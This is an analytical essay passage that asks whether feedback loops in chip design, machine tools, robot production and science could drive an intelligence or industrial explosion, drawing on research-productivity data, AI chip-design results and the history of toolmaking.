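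Steady exponential growth that requires rapidly growing effort suggests a weak feedback loop. If better computers had made engineers productive enough to offset the growing difficulty, the same number of engineers could have kept the doublings on pace, and any further gain in productivity would have sped them up. Instead, companies needed 18 times the effort to maintain the same percentage growth rate. Measured productivity fell even though each dollar of that effort bought far more computing in 2014 than in 1971, which should have raised it. Jed may still be right that computers helped a great deal, since productivity could have fallen much further without them.

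Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring progress in percentages. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were at the start, so it is hardly surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than going from one to two. That's a reasonable point about the word "harder". A unit of research effort added something like 160,000 times as many transistors to each chip in 2014 as in 1971. But percentages are the right measure for judging whether growth is an explosion.

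The same numbers also give some support to the case for an explosion. An 18-fold rise in effort is a little over four doublings. Density doubled about 21 times in that period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about five times for each doubling of all research inputs. In other words, returns to research effort (r) are about 5.

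Bloom and colleagues' result and an r of 5 are compatible because they concern different parts of the loop. Research improved chips greatly, but better chips did little to increase the amount of research. While density rose about three-million-fold, research effort rose only 18-fold, and companies had to pay for that increase. If AI programs running on chips did all the research, each doubling of computing power per dollar would buy roughly twice as many researchers. They could find more than one further doubling, so each doubling would come sooner than the last. Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that this loop would accelerate by itself, if AI did all the thinking and regulation or other human obstacles didn't slow it down.

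The historical figure of 5 is too high for that scenario because it includes experiments and equipment as well as thought, and AI researchers would provide only the thought. Forethought allows for this and still expects more than one doubling of output for each doubling of input. That seems plausible, but nobody has observed chip research in which the amount of thinking grew quickly without rapid growth in laboratories.

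### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

AI programs that help design chips tighten the loop, because they run on chips themselves. Google's AlphaChip, published in *Nature* in 2021, was an early and much-publicized example. It treats macro placement like a board game. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes how AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and puts down one block at a time. The program uses reinforcement learning, trying many layouts and adjusting its behavior according to their scores. Google reported that it took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts, who could need months.

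Other researchers had trouble confirming this. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released, and reported in 2023 that older techniques often gave better layouts. One of these was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops keeping those that make it worse. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips, had used much less computing power and had stopped the training too early.

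The criticism about practice is serious because learning from earlier chips was the main point of the method. In August 2024 Google released a version of AlphaChip that had already practiced, and the San Diego group added it to their tests. Google has also used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, called TPUs, so the program is clearly useful, but its advantage over the best older software is much less certain. The 2026 paper on expert-level placement describes an attempt to close a remaining gap by having programs learn from human experts' layouts.

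The size of the benefit matters more to the loop than whether AlphaChip or the human experts produced the better layout. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that AlphaChip's layouts for one generation of TPU needed about 6% less wiring than the experts' layouts. Even if that figure is right, placement is one stage of design, and 6% less wiring makes a chip only slightly better.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to code and keeps the ones that score well. One of its changes removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices in Google's TPU chips. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still gave correct answers and put the change into an upcoming chip. DeepMind noted that ordinary design software would have found the same improvement at a later stage, so the change probably did not make the final chip any better. It does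 show that AI can find improvements in a circuit that experts have already optimized.

### Faster design and better chips in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing much larger parts of the work. The best-documented case is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI and the chipmaker Broadcom designed to run language models. OpenAI (2026) reported that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with OpenAI's models speeding up parts of the process. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, two to three years is normal. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, count from when OpenAI hired the first members of the team and get about 16 months, which is still fast. Neither figure shows how much of the time saved was due to AI, since a team that designs a chip for one purpose can also save time by leaving a lot out.

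Designing a chip faster shortens each cycle of the loop, while designing a better chip raises the gain, because it gives the next round more computing power. *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026) describes a case of faster design without a better chip. Eighteen high-school students with no experience worked in eight groups with an AI assistant, and every group designed a working video chip in 90 minutes. But the chips used a manufacturing process from around 2001, and nobody would use them to design the next generation.

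OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at its peak as the systems it was compared with. AI helped fit more computing power on the chip by optimizing its arithmetic circuits, but OpenAI attributes most of the advantage to designing the chip, memory and network together for language models, which was a decision people made. OpenAI gives no separate figure for AI's contribution.

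Smaller experiments isolate that contribution better. *EvolVE* (2026) used an AI search program to improve four human-designed circuits. The program made no real progress on the first, where the human design was already very good. On the second, it cut the delay by 12%. On the third, it saved 6% of the area but used more power, which canceled out the benefit. The fourth improved by 36% on a combined measure of speed, power and area.

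Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, gave AI agents 11 design tasks. Some agents wrote the detailed circuit description directly, while others began in a higher-level language and then refined the detailed description. The designs from the second group ran on average 2.6 times as fast. This fits Lenat's explanation of EURISKO's troubles, that a program's success depended on how its ideas were written down. People created the higher-level language, and it let the agents use design knowledge that experts had built into it.

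The boldest result is Frostbite, a new processor architecture that AI agents designed from scratch. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple in-order core, which carries out instructions strictly one after another. On the 15 test programs without AI tuning, it did 3.83 times as much. These figures come from tests run before anyone had manufactured the chip. The comparison also leaves out the fastest processors, which do not work in order.

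Older software still checks whether an AI's design works. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), agents write programs that produce a circuit and its layout. The agents then run the usual simulations and checks, read the results, guess what went wrong and try again. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three big makers of design software, all sell AI agents now, and Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the older tools check all of these agents' work. Both the agents and the checks run faster on better chips. Yudkowsky's test would therefore have a different result today, because a design team that had to use ten-year-old computers would lose most of its AI help as well as its best simulations.

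### The months in the factory

Design software does little to shorten the time chips spend in the factory. An advanced wafer takes about three months and more than a thousand steps to process. Fortune (2026) reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, also makes Jalapeño. The finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Forethought estimates that putting a new technology into existing factories takes months, producing a useful stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years.

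If the Jalapeño team started in the middle of 2024 and took 16 months to reach tape-out, it got there in about October 2025. OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its data centers by the end of 2026, about 14 months later. Adding the nine months of design gives a cycle of about 23 months.

If AI had made the design work instant, 14 of those 23 months would have remained, and the cycle would have been only about 1.6 times as fast. The 14 months include testing and programming the chip, which AI can also speed up. If AI had made everything instant except four months of manufacturing and packaging, the cycle would have been nearly six times as fast. A bigger speedup would require changes in the factory.

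The cycle has not become shorter overall. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, about a decade before Jalapeño. The first TPU was much simpler than Jalapeño, so this doesn't mean engineers have become slower. It fits Jed's remark that they use better tools to take on harder designs.

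A cycle of about two years applies only to new chip designs made in existing factories. Denser transistors need a new manufacturing process, and sometimes a new kind of machine, which can take much longer. Researchers began working on extreme ultraviolet lithography in the 1980s, and chips made with it first sold in large numbers around 2019. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better within the current approach, and about a million times better before they reach a physical limit on how little energy ordinary computing can use. Most of that improvement would therefore depend on the slower cycle.

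Engineers can speed up computing without manufacturing new chips by improving the software that runs on existing ones. When OpenAI had AI rewrite selected parts of one language model's code for the Jalapeño chip, the new versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. That speedup is about as large as the chip's own advantage in work per watt, although it applies only to those parts of the model.

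## Machine tools that make machine tools

The equipment in a chip factory is a product of a much older loop, in which people use machine tools to make machine tools. A machine tool is a power-driven machine that cuts or shapes metal. A lathe spins a bar against a cutter to make it round, a planer cuts flat surfaces, and a milling machine cuts with a rotating toothed wheel. People can use these tools to make more of them because most of their parts have shapes the tools can cut. Machinists can turn the shafts of a new lathe on an old one and flatten its bed on a planer. People then fit the parts together.

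The loop also included other machines. Carlsson (1983), in *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective*, thinks James Watt's steam engine of 1775 would probably have failed without John Wilkinson's new boring machine, which could cut a cylinder that was round enough. Steam engines then gave ironmakers more power, iron became cheaper and replaced wood in other machines, and engineers needed more machine tools to cut it.

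### How a tool can make a better tool

Copying alone reduces accuracy. A lathe with a slightly bent bed cuts slightly inaccurate parts, and a second lathe built from those parts has the first one's errors plus some of its own. Toolmakers therefore needed a way to build machines more accurate than the ones they already had.

In the 1830s, the English engineer Joseph Whitworth used three metal plates to do this for flat surfaces. His own account, which Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* reproduces, comes down to these steps:

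1. Make three plates, A, B and C, as flat as a planer can.
2. Coat A thinly with color and rub B over it. The color marks the high spots. Scrape them off by hand and repeat until the color spreads evenly.
3. A and B now match, but A could be a shallow dome and B a shallow bowl.
4. Fit C to A in the same way. If A is a dome, C becomes a bowl too.
5. Compare B with C. Two bowls touch only at their rims, so the color reveals the error. Scrape again, and keep comparing all three pairs until every pair matches.

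Let a, b and c be the height of the bulge in the middle of each plate, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates match when their bulges cancel, so a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0. The first two equations make b and c both equal to −a. The third then gives −2a = 0, so all three plates are flat. (Toolmakers also give the plates a quarter turn between comparisons, because three plates with the same twist can match without being flat.)

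None of the plates has to be accurate at the start. The comparison shows where the errors are, and a person removes them.

Whitworth had worked for Henry Maudslay, the leading London toolmaker of the previous generation, who also made flat plates in sets of three. Cantrell (2002), in *Henry Maudslay*, concludes that Maudslay understood why flat surfaces mattered but that Whitworth soon surpassed him in accuracy. According to the Linda Hall Library, Maudslay's surfaces were flat to a thousandth of an inch, and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter.

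Maudslay's own great achievement was a better way to cut screws. Before him, workmen mostly cut screws with a file, a chisel and a hammer. Each nut fitted only its own bolt, so they had to mark the pairs. On Maudslay's screw-cutting lathes, a long lead screw turned in step with the workpiece and pushed the cutter along it, which made the thread even. By changing the gears between the lead screw and the workpiece, a machinist could cut many different threads from one lead screw.

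A lathe copies any error in its lead screw into every screw it cuts, so somebody had to make the first good screw without copying another. Around 1800, Maudslay built a machine that held a slanted steel knife against a turning bar of soft metal. The knife cut a spiral groove, and a second tool deepened it. Maudslay could then use this soft screw as the lead screw in a lathe to cut screws in harder metal.

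He went on to make screws far more precise than a workshop needed. One was five feet long with 50 threads to the inch, and its nut gripped 600 threads at once, which would have evened out the errors in single threads. Another had 100 threads to the inch and was part of a measuring instrument used to settle arguments in his workshop. A hundredth of a turn moved the instrument's steel blocks by a ten-thousandth of an inch. With better measurement, toolmakers could find smaller errors in the next tool.

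### Two centuries of accuracy

Precision engineering began with a tolerance of a tenth of an inch, according to a review quoted in Isegoria's *How precision engineers created the modern world*. The Yoshioka Lab at the University of Tokyo is now developing a "mother machine" that moves in steps of one nanometer, a millionth of a millimeter.

| Period | Example | Error or smallest step, in nanometers |
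|---|---|---|
| 1770s | Early machine parts | 2,540,000 |
| Early 1800s | Maudslay's flat surfaces | 25,400 |
| About 1840 | Whitworth's flat surfaces | 254 |
| 2020s | Yoshioka Lab's machine | 1 |

These figures measure different things, and the smallest step a machine can take is usually finer than the accuracy of what it makes. If we take them at face value, the error halved about every five years before 1840 and about every 23 years afterwards. Better tools kept helping people make better tools, but progress slowed. There is also little room left to improve on this scale, since an iron atom is about a quarter of a nanometer across.

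Accuracy is not the only thing that improved. Later toolmakers also made their machines faster, more automatic and easier to use.

### Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars

Much of that later progress came from the United States. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, traced how toolmakers there solved a problem for one industry and then sold the solution to the next. American gunmakers wanted interchangeable parts, so that any trigger would fit any gun, and for that they needed machines that could cut the same shape over and over. By 1880, milling machines made up at least a quarter of the machines in some gun factories.

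Sewing machines needed similar parts, and their manufacturers adopted several of the gunmakers' methods. In 1856 they began to use drop forging, in which a heavy hammer forces hot metal into a mold. Brown and Sharpe of Rhode Island made both sewing machines and machine tools, and sold its first machine tool in 1861 to a firm with a contract for army muskets.

Bicycles came next. Albert Pope built his first in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Connecticut. Bicycles have ball bearings, which work well only if the balls are hard, round and all the same size, so manufacturers needed better grinding machines. When demand for bicycles fell, some of these firms switched to cars. After 1900 carmakers became the toolmakers' largest customers, buying 25 to 30% of their output.

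Industries with very different products needed the same operations on metal, which Rosenberg called "technological convergence". Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, stresses that toolmakers built up a shared pool of knowledge this way. This is a feedback loop, but the new problems, and the money to solve them, came mostly from the gun, bicycle and car industries rather than from toolmaking itself. Carlsson likewise judges that between 1850 and 1900, customers' demands changed machine tools more than new technical possibilities did.

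### Did the loop speed up by itself?

McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, found from Brown and Sharpe's records that the company shipped 95 machine tools in 1870, 184 in 1880, 574 in 1890 and 1,666 in 1900. Shipments grew by about 7% a year in the first decade, 12% in the second and 11% in the third, so the growth rate rose once and then levelled off. McDougall connects the growth with new products, since makers of cash registers, bicycles and electrical equipment began to place large orders after 1885, as did government arsenals.

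The records also show how little of the output went straight back into the loop. Of the machines whose buyers McDougall could identify, only about 11% went to other toolmakers. (Brown and Sharpe also kept some for its own use, which the figure leaves out.)

For the whole country, Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, gives the number of machines in use in 1930 and the number made in 1929:

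| Machine tool | In use, 1930 | Made, 1929 | Years of output needed to equal the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lathes | 300,000 | 24,000 | 12.5 |
| Milling machines | 120,000 | 6,000 | 20 |
| Grinding machines | 200,000 | 19,000 | 10.5 |

So at that pace the stock could have doubled in roughly 10 to 20 years, if no machines had worn out or gone abroad. Growth was no faster at the end of the century. The president of the toolmaker Mitsui Seiki told Cutting Tool Engineering, a trade magazine, that yearly world demand roughly doubled from $30 billion in 1990 to $60 billion in 2000.

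Toolmakers could have reproduced their own equipment much faster than that. The American industry had 47,000 workers in 1929 and made 49,000 lathes, milling machines and grinding machines. If it owned about one machine tool per worker, which is only a guess, a year's output would have duplicated its tools. The industry would still have needed castings, steel and motors from other companies.

A toolmaker who doubled its machines every year would soon have run out of workers and customers. The lack of customers was clearest in 1908, when sales by American toolmakers fell from $41.3 million to $16.8 million after a financial panic, even though the factories and skills were still there.

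Skill was scarce for much longer. Carlsson notes that a shortage of trained mechanics was one reason American gunmakers turned to machines, and in Maudslay's day craftsmen still finished much of the work with chisels and files. Materials set limits too. Stronger steels let machinists cut faster around 1900, but only on sturdier machines, and Carlsson doubts that these advances would have mattered as much without the electric motor, which came from outside the industry.

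Better tools do not seem to have made toolmakers more inventive, either. Thomson counted patents for metalworking lathes, which rose from about 22 a year around 1880 to 92 around 1920, while the number of machinery workers rose more than fivefold. Patents per worker therefore fell by about 20%, or by about 60% if measured from 1870. Patents are a rough measure of invention, but there is no sign here of a self-accelerating loop.

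### Robots that build robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine tools, seems to come much closer to a loop without people. Industrial Automation India, a trade publication, describes FANUC production lines that run by themselves for weeks while robots assemble other robots.

FANUC itself claims less automation. It says robots can keep its machining factories running through nights and weekends with nobody there, but workers and robots assemble heavy parts together. When FANUC moved its machining to a new factory in 2024, it listed changing the jaws that grip the work in a lathe among the jobs it had newly automated. People still design, program and repair the robots. FANUC's planned robotics factory in Michigan should add 225 jobs, according to MarkLines' *FANUC to invest USD 90 million to build new robotics factory in Michigan*.

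Using more robots in its own factories would not make FANUC grow much faster. The International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750,000th robot* reports that the company was making about 8,000 robots a month, could make 11,000, and used "thousands" in its own factories. If that means fewer than 10,000, FANUC could have replaced every one of them with about five weeks' output. It sold most of its robots to carmakers and other manufacturers, and more than a quarter of its capacity stood idle because, as in 1908, there were too few customers.

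FANUC also depends on many other companies. It says it carries out the whole of production, from machining parts to final testing, and its factories also press, cast and paint. But other companies mine the ore, smelt the metal and make the processors for the controllers.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people tend to forget this kind of dependence. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) groups together several popular visions of the future in which some part of the economy needs unusually little from the rest. One is the "genie", a tiny factory that takes in a few standard molecules and makes almost anything, including more genies. Hanson points out that real factories depend on a worldwide web of other factories, mines, dumps and transport lines. That division of labor made people rich, and he expects them to keep it for a long time.

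The argument works well against a small, isolated group of machines that copies itself. A lathe, a robot arm and a furnace could make many of one another's parts, but not a modern processor, and they would work far less efficiently than specialized factories. The argument works less well against an entire automated economy, which could keep the division of labor without the people. In that case the loop has to pass through every industry that supplies another, and the slowest of these industries limits the speed of the whole loop.

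### The industrial explosion

The opposing case starts from that larger loop. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, machines that build things on a very small scale.

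Reinvestment explains how growth could be much faster than in the past. Suppose a hypothetical economy has equipment worth 100. Each year it makes 100 worth of goods, and 10 worth of equipment wears out. If people put 20% of the output back into equipment, the stock grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. If they put all of it back, the stock grows by 90% a year and doubles in about 13 months. Today that would be pointless because the extra machines would have no workers. Robots can remove this limit because they can do the work and factories can make more of them.

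In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving calculated how fast US industries could grow as a whole if all their output went into expanding them. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, robots it can control, and no new technology.

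| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

Binder finds that making the robots ten times more expensive would not change the growth rate much. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces $30 an hour of human labor pays for itself in six weeks.

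A steady doubling every year would be astonishing, but it would not strictly be an explosion, because the growth rate would be constant. Growth would accelerate earlier, as robots took over. In Binder's model of that period, electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in two. Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to keep shrinking afterwards, because manufacturers cut costs as they gain experience. In the early 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for a doubling every week.

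One objection is that some jobs may be hard to automate. Binder replies that people freed from all other work could do those jobs. If one task in 20 still needs a person, production can grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it runs short of workers, and by then AI may be able to do those tasks too. This limit again follows from Amdahl's law, and it depends heavily on the share of tasks that need people. If that share were one in five, production could grow only fivefold, or just over two doublings, and millions of people would have to retrain and move.

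Raw materials limit growth less than they seem to. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. When cheap oil ran out, an economy could switch to solar and nuclear power, but it would double more slowly. Governments might also forbid the robots, but Binder thinks a complete ban would be hard to maintain, since any country that broke it would become far richer and better armed.

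The calculation is more open to doubt. It assumes that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so that doubling the inputs doubles the output. The method has a good record over short periods. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percent. Predicting 20-fold growth in a few years is a much harder test. New factories need particular machines, and a larger supply of something else can't make up for a shortage of them.

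Someone also has to want the output. Toolmakers in 1908 and FANUC more recently could have made more machines than they sold. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of what they make because their rivals will do the same. That seems plausible for countries in an arms race, but less certain for companies that sell to people with limited incomes.

### Robot production in 2026

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that the number was doubling every six months. They warn against reading much into this, because most humanoids can't yet do much useful work and buyers mainly want them for research or publicity. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, which do a great deal of useful work, and that number had been doubling every eight years.

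Production can grow much faster when buyers are desperate. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. That supports the view that demand often held manufacturing back. But the government converted existing car factories, which a country can do only until it runs out of them.

For humanoids, the first delay would be building the factories, which takes six to nine months in China if money isn't a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Staffing them would be fairly easy. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. If each robot could replace one worker, less than a week's output could fill all those jobs. Automating final assembly would therefore do little by itself, since most of the work is in making the parts.

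The scarcest parts are precision reducers, sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one common type, and the world makes about three million of those a year. If all of them went to humanoids, that would be enough for about 500,000. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer production 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. These estimates are for factories run by people. Robots could speed up production only after manufacturers had put many capable ones to work.

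## Science that improves science

Scientists depend on instruments much as toolmakers depended on better measurements to build more accurate lathes. One group's discovery becomes another group's instrument or method, and leads to discoveries that were impossible without it. In the 2017 essay that MIRI answered, Chollet called science possibly the closest thing to a self-improving AI that we can observe. Science is therefore the best test of his claim that self-improving systems make only linear progress.

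### From X-rays to gene editing

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895. In 1912 Max von Laue and his colleagues found that crystals scatter them into a pattern of spots, and William and Lawrence Bragg soon worked out how to calculate the positions of the atoms from the pattern. Dorothy Hodgkin's group used this method, X-ray crystallography, to find the structure of penicillin in 1945. X-ray photographs by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling helped James Watson and Francis Crick find the structure of DNA in 1953. Crystallographers have since supplied most of the 200,000 or so structures in a public database of proteins. Google DeepMind used that database to train AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Crystallographers now use AlphaFold's predictions as a first guess when they work out a new structure.

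Another chain begins with the enzymes that cells use to copy their DNA. In 1977, Frederick Sanger's group used one to read DNA. They made partial copies of a stretch of DNA, each ending at a known letter of DNA's four-letter chemical code, and sorted the copies by length to get the order of the letters. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later. In 2005, biologists comparing sequences in public databases noticed that many bacteria store pieces of virus DNA in their own. That discovery led to CRISPR gene editing in 2012, which geneticists now use to find out what sequenced genes do.

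Scientific discoveries do help produce further discoveries, but the cycles were long. The first X-ray diffraction patterns from crystals came 17 years after the discovery of X-rays, the structure of DNA 41 years after that, and Sanger's method for sequencing DNA another 24 years later. At each step, people trained in one field had to learn what people in another had found.

### Chollet's model of discovery

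In *The Singularity is not coming*, a blog post written five years before the essay on intelligence explosions, Chollet (2012) first claimed that scientific progress is linear. He notes that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years. Computers became a million times faster after 1960. Yet physicists did not understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and many of the best algorithms still dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

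Chollet simulated a new field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each spends 100 units of effort on whichever remaining discoveries bring the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves a total impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this decline exponential and concludes that exponentially growing resources only offset it, which leaves linear progress.

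The numbers don't fit that conclusion. In an exponential decline, each score would be the same fraction of the one before, but the second is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, so total impact grows roughly as the square root of total effort. The model's assumptions imply the same rule until researchers have collected about two thirds of all the impact in the field. Under this rule, if effort doubles every decade, total impact rises by about 41% a decade, which is exponential growth until the field runs out of discoveries.

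Chollet presented the model as something from "a random blog" and admitted he had no data. In his companion model of an AI that researches AI, progress eventually slows towards zero. But he conceded that it could be exponential at the start if there are enough big discoveries to make, and the start is the part that concerns people who worry about an intelligence explosion.

### What to count

Chollet later added a note to the post saying that data now support it, citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen. They asked scientists to choose the more important discovery from pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. Describing the result in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet says that important discoveries aren't getting closer together in time, as they should be if science were producing exponentially more knowledge.

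The survey is good evidence that the best discoveries haven't become dramatically better. It is weaker evidence about the total number of great discoveries, because the Nobel committees give out about the same number of prizes each year, however many discoveries deserve one. The survey also stops at the end of the 1980s because, according to Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize. Matt Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, reports that before the 1970s about 90% of prizes went to work from the previous twenty years, and that by 2015 the share was closer to 50%. The shortage of prizes for recent work could be a sign of decline, or the committees may have built up a longer queue of deserving work.

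Other measures give curves of very different shapes:

| Measure | Record | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per year | Up 5 to 9% a year | Exponential |
| Cost of reading a human genome | Fell about 100,000-fold in twenty years | Exponential |
| Efficiency of the US economy | Up about 1.5% a year | Exponential |
| US crop yields | Roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015 | Fits either |
| New drugs approved per year in the US | Little trend since 1970 | Linear total |
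| Longest life expectancy of women in any country | Up 2.4 years per decade since 1840 | Linear |

Chollet reasonably dismisses the number of papers as a measure of progress, because it mostly reflects how many people work in science. In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, Milojević (2015) tried to measure the range of ideas instead, by counting the different concepts in samples of 10,000 title phrases, or about 3,000 articles. Across 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, the range of ideas often grew at different times from the number of papers. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) found that in computational linguistics, the number of papers grew exponentially while the number of concepts per sample grew slowly. But a sample of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones, so the count can't keep doubling, whatever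 scientists do. It measures how varied research is at one time, and can't show whether total knowledge grows linearly or exponentially.

Life expectancy is Chollet's best example, but whether its progress looks linear also depends on the scale. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. If better medicine halved the risk at every age, a 68-year-old would face the risk a 60-year-old faces now, and people would live about eight years longer. Halving the risk again would add about eight more years. So when the risk of dying falls exponentially, life expectancy rises in a straight line.

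To judge a feedback loop, it makes sense to ask how much new knowledge and better tools help the next researcher.

### Research productivity since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues ask nearly the same question. Many economic models had assumed that a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate forever. As with chips, that would require better tools and knowledge to offset the growing difficulty.

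For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured research results by the growth of total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor, equipment and other inputs. They measured effort as they did for chips. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. At that pace, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

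Crops are easier to measure because an ear of corn today is much like one from 1969. The next table covers 1969 to 2009. The narrow measure counts only research on better seeds, and the broad one adds research on protecting crops, for example with pesticides.

| Crop | Effort, narrow | Research productivity, narrow | Effort, broad | Research productivity, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold | Up 5.3-fold | Down 12-fold |
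| Soybeans | Up 23-fold | Down 19-fold | Up 7.3-fold | Down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | Up 11-fold | Down 3.8-fold | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | Up 6.1-fold | Down 12-fold | Up 2.0-fold | Down 3.8-fold |

In medicine, drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell fivefold. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of published clinical trials. For each trial, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. But this ratio had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

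The 13-year figure is a historical average, and it would probably have been different if research had moved at a different pace. If discoveries become harder as researchers make more of them, research productivity falls faster when effort grows faster. Bloom and colleagues think this is why productivity fell so quickly in chip research. Each doubling of research effort brought about five doublings in chip density, but only about 0.3 of a doubling in the efficiency of the economy. By this measure, chips were among the most rewarding subjects to research, and most of science gave much lower returns.

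### Objections to the decline

One objection is that researchers shifted away from the outcomes Bloom and colleagues measured. Crop scientists, for instance, also work on drought resistance, which doesn't raise yields in a wet year. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, accepts this but doubts it explains much of the measured fall in research productivity. For research on corn yields to be as productive as ever, the share of corn research aimed at yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95%.

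Another objection, also raised about chips, is that percentages are the wrong measure. Clancy imagines a cook who invents one recipe a year. The cook's recipe book grows by 10% a year when it has 10 recipes and by 1% when it has 100, even though inventing recipes has not become harder. The objection is weaker for corn than for chips, because corn yields only about doubled, so counting in bushels would shrink the decline by a factor of only about two. It doesn't apply to medicine, where Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life rather than percentages. Clancy adds that the cook in the economists' models gets a better kitchen every year, so a constant number of cooks should be able to invent recipes faster and faster.

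Perhaps progress comes mainly from opening new fields, as steam power gave way to electricity and then to electronics. Each field could then decline without science as a whole declining. Chollet raises this possibility as an objection to his own model. The figures for the whole US economy count against it, because they include the new fields and still show a steep decline.

Later studies have mostly found the same decline in research productivity, according to Clancy's review. Bloom and colleagues had found it at more than 85% of the American companies they studied. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found a similar decline among German companies and a steeper one among Chinese companies. Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) found that research productivity rose in some Japanese industries and fell in others, with no statistically significant decline overall, and that it rose in German information services.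 Research productivity has a strong tendency to fall, but exceptions can last for decades.

### Why research became harder

The simplest explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. Later ones need more thought and often more expensive equipment.

The economist Benjamin Jones has another explanation, usually called the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything. Bloom and colleagues cite his 2009 finding that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. If training takes five years longer and careers end at the same age, each researcher has five fewer years to make discoveries. Larger teams also spend more time on coordination.

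Yudkowsky mostly blamed institutions, and wrote in his reply to Chollet that people were "mostly just doing science wrong". One of his examples is a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this to show how badly human brains work together when they can communicate only by slow speech. Milojević's results partly fit this view, since papers by large teams covered a smaller range of ideas than the same number of papers by small teams. But large teams may also take on narrower problems because the broad ones are gone.

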